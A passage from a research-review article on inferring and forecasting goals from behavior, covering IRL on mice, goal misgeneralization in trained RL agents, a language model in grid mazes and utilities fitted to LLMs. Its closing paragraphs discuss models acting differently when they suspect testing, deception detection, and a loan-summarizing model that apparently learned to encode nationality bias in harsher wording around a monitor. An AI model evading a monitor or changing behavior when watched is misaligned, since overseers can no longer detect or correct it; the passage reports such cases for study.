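PRISM could be scored just as strictly. For each move, someone with the code could run the gate once for every possible action, divide each probability by their sum, and score the normalized probability of the action the mouse took. Alternatively, they could train the gate on earlier actions only.

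Sheng and colleagues designed PRISM to describe a recording afterward, and using the current action is fine for that purpose. The goals it infers may be right even if the score is inflated. In a simulated grid where an agent gives up after repeatedly running into barriers, PRISM's estimate of the current goal followed the agent's hidden frustration count, even though the gate never received that count.

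Hindsight can also affect how researchers interpret the goals. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the rewarded side changed during the experiment. The mice chose correctly in 86 percent of the trials that the method labeled "exploitation", but in only 64 and 56 percent of trials with the other two labels. The method used the mice's choices to assign the labels, so some of this difference is expected.

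### Predicting actions and generating behavior

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring goals that switch or change gradually with experience. The method found a small set of goals that mice switched among during a cricket hunt, and it tracked how mice's rewards changed as they learned a labyrinth with cues.

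In both cases, Jha and colleagues used the models to predict held-out actions and then to simulate longer stretches of behavior. The simulations reproduced key features of the animals' performance. A model has to produce its own actions in a simulation, so it can't succeed by receiving the next one in advance. PRISM's gate, for example, would have no current action to use until the simulated mouse had moved.

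A simulation can still reproduce much of an animal's behavior without the right goals. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated mice that followed only four turning biases, such as a tendency to alternate left and right. They explored new dead ends about 87 percent as efficiently as real mice, compared with 60 percent for a random walk. For mice without a water port, the same biases explained 51 percent of the variation in how often they visited each dead end. An inferred "explore" goal should therefore predict behavior that these biases can't.

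### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Brain recordings can help check an attributed goal without relying on predictions of behavior. In one experiment, mice wandered an empty arena while researchers measured dopamine, a signaling chemical linked to reward, in part of the brain. Software divided the mice's movements into short units such as grooming, sniffing and running. To infer a reward, researchers treat the current unit as the state and the next one as the action.

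Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to 159 sequences from this experiment. With five goals, the correlations between the inferred rewards and average dopamine levels were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a distribution of rewards for each action, because dopamine varies even when a mouse makes the same transition. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, higher than for a method that infers a single number for each action. Their reward distribution also matched the shape of the dopamine measurements more closely than one from an earlier Bayesian method.

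These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. But the methods inferred the rewards from behavior alone, so agreement with dopamine is evidence separate from how closely they fit the behavior. Such evidence can also help answer questions that behavior can't settle. For example, a mouse that likes grooming and its mirror image have rewards with opposite signs, so if one reward correlates with dopamine at 0.3, the other correlates at −0.3.

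To use this result to choose between them, one has to assume that more dopamine means more reward. A well-known alternative theory is that dopamine signals how much better things have turned out than the animal expected. That quantity is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the original reward plus potential shaping, so it predicts the same behavior as the original. Recordings that matched one of the two rewards better would favor it only under the corresponding theory of dopamine.

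Another possibility is that the inferred reward and dopamine both vary with how often a mouse makes each transition. An investigator could test whether the inferred reward still predicts dopamine after accounting for those frequencies.

Behavioral scores from the arena give some support to the reward models. Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL with two models that divide behavior into similar modes but learn only which movement tends to follow which. Every version of SWIRL predicted the held-out sequences better than both. A model with a single fixed reward scored −2.206, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the nine movements, which would score −2.197. According to their own analysis, though, the simplest SWIRL and the simpler rival have the same structure in this setting, apart from the reward. The better score may therefore come from easier fitting rather than from the mice having rewards.

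### New runs in the same maze

Most of the labyrinth tests use held-out trajectories from the same mice in the same maze, where the port never moves. The researchers also pooled the mice's trajectories before splitting them, so the scores don't show how well the inferred goals would predict a new mouse's behavior.

Because the maze's corridors form a tree, there is only one route between any two nodes. Blocking a corridor on the way to the water would therefore leave the mouse no way to reach it. Testing whether the mouse takes the best detour would require a maze with loops.

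The existing data would allow a harder test. Rosenberg and colleagues also recorded mice that had plenty of water at home and no water port in the maze. Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues fitted new rewards to these mice. They could instead have kept the home goal inferred from the thirsty mice, removed the water goal, and checked how well the result predicted the behavior of the mice that had water. It might predict their trips home but little else, since these mice spent 95 percent of their time in the maze exploring.

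Rosenberg and colleagues did run one intervention to test whether the mice found the water port by following scent marks they had left in the maze. After several hours, the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees and rearranged the openings so that its layout stayed the same. Any scent trail to the port now led to the dead end opposite it. Three of the four mice tested went to the port on their first trip without visiting that dead end. The fourth visited it once and then found the water.

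Visits to the opposite dead end rose to 1.8 times their earlier rate, so the mice weren't completely ignoring the old cues. But they still visited the real port about five times as often as the dead end. A forecast based on reaching the port's location would have predicted most of this, while one based only on following the scent would have wrongly predicted that the mice would go to the dead end.

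## Forecasts of trained AI agents

Developers usually know which reward they used to train an AI agent. That reward is the obvious first guess at the agent's goal, but it can be wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the top right corner instead.

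### What the training reward leaves open

In the training mazes, the cheese is always in the corner. If the corner is six steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, the first step along the shortest route is worth 0.59 whether the reward is for reaching the cheese or the corner, and each wrong turn loses the same amount under both rewards. Boltzmann forecasts based on the two rewards are therefore identical in every training maze, so held-out runs from those mazes can't show which goal predicts the agent better. Maximum entropy goal-directedness wouldn't have distinguished the goals either, because both would have scored equally high.

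The same ambiguity arises in training. The training algorithm adjusts the network only in response to the rewards collected, and a mouse that heads for the corner collects as much as one that looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues suggest that which goal the network learns depends largely on which is easier to learn. They liken the problem to the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh describe in IRL.

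In another of their experiments, an agent learned a platform game in which the only reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

The agent's *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. A forecaster who treated those estimates as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or return to it, and would have been wrong every time.

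A forecaster also needs to know what the training levels contained. When the coin was randomly placed in 2 percent of them, the agent went for the coin in new levels much more often than when it was randomly placed in none, although the reward was the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt the cheese maze to study how to prevent such failures in training.

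### Which way the mouse will go

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner. Other researchers examined one of these networks, whose training region was five by five squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse it controlled sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. The researchers focused on the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

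The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* fitted a logistic regression to 8,000 random mazes, using four distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. On 2,000 other mazes, the regression was right 83.3 percent of the time, while always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 69.1 percent of the time. A later paper on the same network, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), used three distances and about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. Its average accuracy on held-out mazes was 82.4 percent, against a baseline of 71.4 percent.

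These are early results for a network with 3.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but they are real forecasts of one system's behavior. The baseline forecast, that the mouse always reaches the cheese, is also the one the training reward implies, because a competent agent that wanted only the cheese would always reach it. This forecast was right in 71.4 percent of the later mazes. A forecast that the mouse always goes to the corner could have been right in at most the other 28.6 percent. The regression closed 38 percent of the gap between the cheese forecast and perfect accuracy. No method could have closed the whole gap, because the network chooses its moves partly at random.

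The regression contains no reward or planner, but its results limit which rewards could explain the mouse's behavior. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. Discounting can explain the effect of the number of steps, and a cheese reward that is larger near the corner can explain the effect of the corner.

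The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain. Suppose the path to the cheese is ten steps long in two mazes, but the cheese is two squares away in a straight line in one and eight in the other. If everything else is equal, a planner with fixed rewards for the cheese and the corner makes the same forecast for both. The real network was more likely to steer the mouse to the cheese when the cheese was visually closer, even though it received a picture of the whole maze at every step. A forecaster would probably have to add this tendency to the planner, then freeze the modified planner and score it on the same held-out mazes as the regression. Even that forecast would miss some runs, because in certain mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

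The fourth distance in the forum post, from the decision square to the corner, shows why it is risky to infer goals directly from such regressions. The researchers expected the mouse to go for the cheese less often when this distance was large, but the regression showed the opposite. On its own, the distance had the expected effect. The paper left this distance out of the main analysis.

Mini and colleagues also found eleven channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, that tracked the cheese. They replaced those channels' activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 percent. This is stronger evidence than the behavioral forecast alone that the cheese's location affects the mouse's choice.

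### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues prompted GPT-OSS-20B, the maze-walking language model from the beginning of this reference, to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. They showed it the whole grid as text before each move. The grids had 7 to 15 squares a side and six densities of walls. They generated ten grids of each kind and ran the model ten times on each grid, then counted how many of its moves were optimal, meaning they were on a shortest route.

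| Squares per side | Moves that were optimal in the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the map decoded from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

Wall density affected the share of optimal moves more than grid size did. Every move was optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because a dense maze usually has only one optimal move at each step. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so even random moves would be optimal about half the time.

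Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance across 300 pairs of grids. A forecaster can therefore reasonably apply a grid's error rate to its mirror image. But the comparison used averages, so it doesn't show that the model took the mirror image of its earlier route. Where several routes are equally short, the model could always go up first and still score the same.

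Scoring an agent only on its stated goal can miss a tendency to move toward useless keys. When a key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door gone, 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the useless key. Yet 97.2 percent of all its moves were optimal for reaching the goal, so an investigator who scored only the stated goal would have judged the agent almost perfect.

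In the grids with two equally short routes, such a score can't show the preference for the key. The model's share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key present (76.0 percent) than in a matching grid without one (74.3 percent).

A log score would detect the preference if the investigator scored the right moves. Suppose that in the grids without a door, one move is optimal and one of the other three leads toward the key. A forecast that accounts for the key can shift probability among the three suboptimal moves, but the model rarely makes one, so the score improves by only about 0.01 per move. At the fork between the two routes, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs, so raising the forecast for the key's side from 0.5 to 0.673 improves the score by 0.06. These gains use numbers fitted to the same runs, so a proper test would need new runs.

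It would also need better baselines. A move in a random direction often approaches the key, so the 75 percent should be compared with the rate for wrong moves in the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues ran a control for the two-route grids, but they don't report how often the model took the same side when there was no key on it.

The prompt is another possible cause, since it explained at length how keys open doors, even for grids with no door. An investigator could distinguish the prompt's effect from a liking for keys by describing the same object as a decoration. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in a small network that received no prompt. They rewarded it only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest.

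### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can also ask a language model to choose between outcomes and fit a utility to its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B" to pairs of outcomes, shown in both orders. The fitted utility of each outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

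P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time. This formula is the planner, with normally distributed noise instead of Boltzmann noise.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues scored the utilities by their accuracy on test choices. This tests prediction, but the new choices have the same form as the old ones.

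Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure and added a harder test. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. If the utilities described the models' goals, the models should have produced better work when promised an outcome they ranked highly.

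Judges who couldn't see the promises compared pairs of texts. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the text written under the first condition.

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or the like), against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
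| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A simple plea improved the models' work, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the result. The forecast relied on the utilities, but it also assumed that the models believed the promise and would work harder for something they wanted. One of those assumptions may be wrong, but a high score on held-out choices doesn't guarantee a good forecast of what a model does in another kind of task.

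*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes closer to the generalization criterion. Its utility function covers the language model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Its planner allows for discounting, short-sightedness, repetition and random lapses. The researchers fitted both to the model's choices in one of three shared-resource games, then predicted its choices in unseen scenarios and in the other two games. The fits kept some predictive value across games. Preferences measured with 15 established choice tasks and questionnaires didn't consistently predict play, which agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

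Forecasts can also come from a model's internal activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits utilities to a model's choices between pairs of tasks, then trains a linear probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations. It tests the probe on 1,000 tasks held out from the study's 6,000, so the score measures how well the probe predicts preferences about tasks it wasn't trained on.

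Work that applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models has mostly measured something other than how well it forecasts behavior. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after developers train it on a reward model. Under their assumptions, training multiplies the probability of each response by e to the power of its reward divided by a constant, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Responses that became more likely therefore have higher rewards. To recover the reward, they train a network on sets of five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, to score the trained model's response highest.

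In a recovery test with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In the retraining test that followed, the original model was trained again on the recovered reward. A judge preferred the new model's answers to the target's in 45.8 to 49.2 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.

Another of the paper's measures shows why this isn't a forecast. The divergence between a model's response probabilities and the target's was 0.0458 for the original model and 0.024 for the retrained one, so about half the difference remained even though the answers were almost equally good. A prediction test would be easy to add. For prompts left out of training, the investigator could take the log of the probability that the network gives to the trained model's response among the five. Giving all five responses equal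 probability would score −1.61.

### Ability, prompts and speech

An agent that fails to reach a goal may still have that goal but lack the ability to reach it. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, both backtracked needlessly and walked toward known dead ends. The researchers dropped those grids from the study because they couldn't tell poor navigation from a weak goal.

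*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with the problem by judging an agent against what its own capabilities would allow. Arghal and colleagues report that the paper finds goal-directedness to be measurably different from performance and consistent across tasks. A forecaster can do something similar by measuring how often the agent errs when no rival goal is present. Suppose the model makes the best move 79 percent of the time in large grids without a key. The forecast for a grid with a key then splits the remaining 21 percent evenly, giving each of the three other moves 7 percent. If the model steps toward the key much more often than that, its ordinary errors don't explain the difference. A simpler test uses two equally short and equally difficult routes, because a lack of skill gives the model no reason to prefer one of them.

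Mistaken beliefs are harder to account for. The decoded maps explain many of the model's wrong moves, but they predict its moves less accurately overall than the real grid does, averaging 82.5 percent against 86.9 percent in the table of grid sizes. Considering several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded maps' accuracy above the real grid's, but it also made more moves count as correct, so the improvement may not mean a better forecast.

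Another objection is that a language model has no goal of its own to predict, because a new instruction can change what it does. The simplest reply is to count the prompt as part of the target system. "This model with this prompt favors routes with keys" is a testable claim. Testing a claim about the model in general requires held-out prompts as well as held-out grids, just as testing a claim about mice requires new mice. A prompt may also change what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a model that contradicts its earlier statements may be answering honestly from beliefs that the prompt altered. A forecaster who responds by revising only the goal makes the kind of error that Bellot and colleagues warn about in their analysis of unknown beliefs.

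A model that suspects it is being tested may also act differently outside the test. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, as do Arghal and colleagues in their 2026 evaluation.

Finally, almost everything a language model does is produce text, so its speech is hard to separate from its actions. Answering "A" to a question about world states is a choice, but nothing happens as a result. Smith and colleagues add that when a prompt casts a model as a deceptive character, it may only be playing the part. Within that scene, the hypothesis that the model wants to deceive and the hypothesis that it is playing someone who does can lead to the same forecasts. The forecasts differ once the investigator removes the scene but still gives the model an opportunity to deceive.

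Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring some nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording. An investigator could tell the model that the monitor is off and that it may state its reasons openly. If it believes this, a model that was working around the monitor should start to mention nationality, while one with a habit should keep writing as before.
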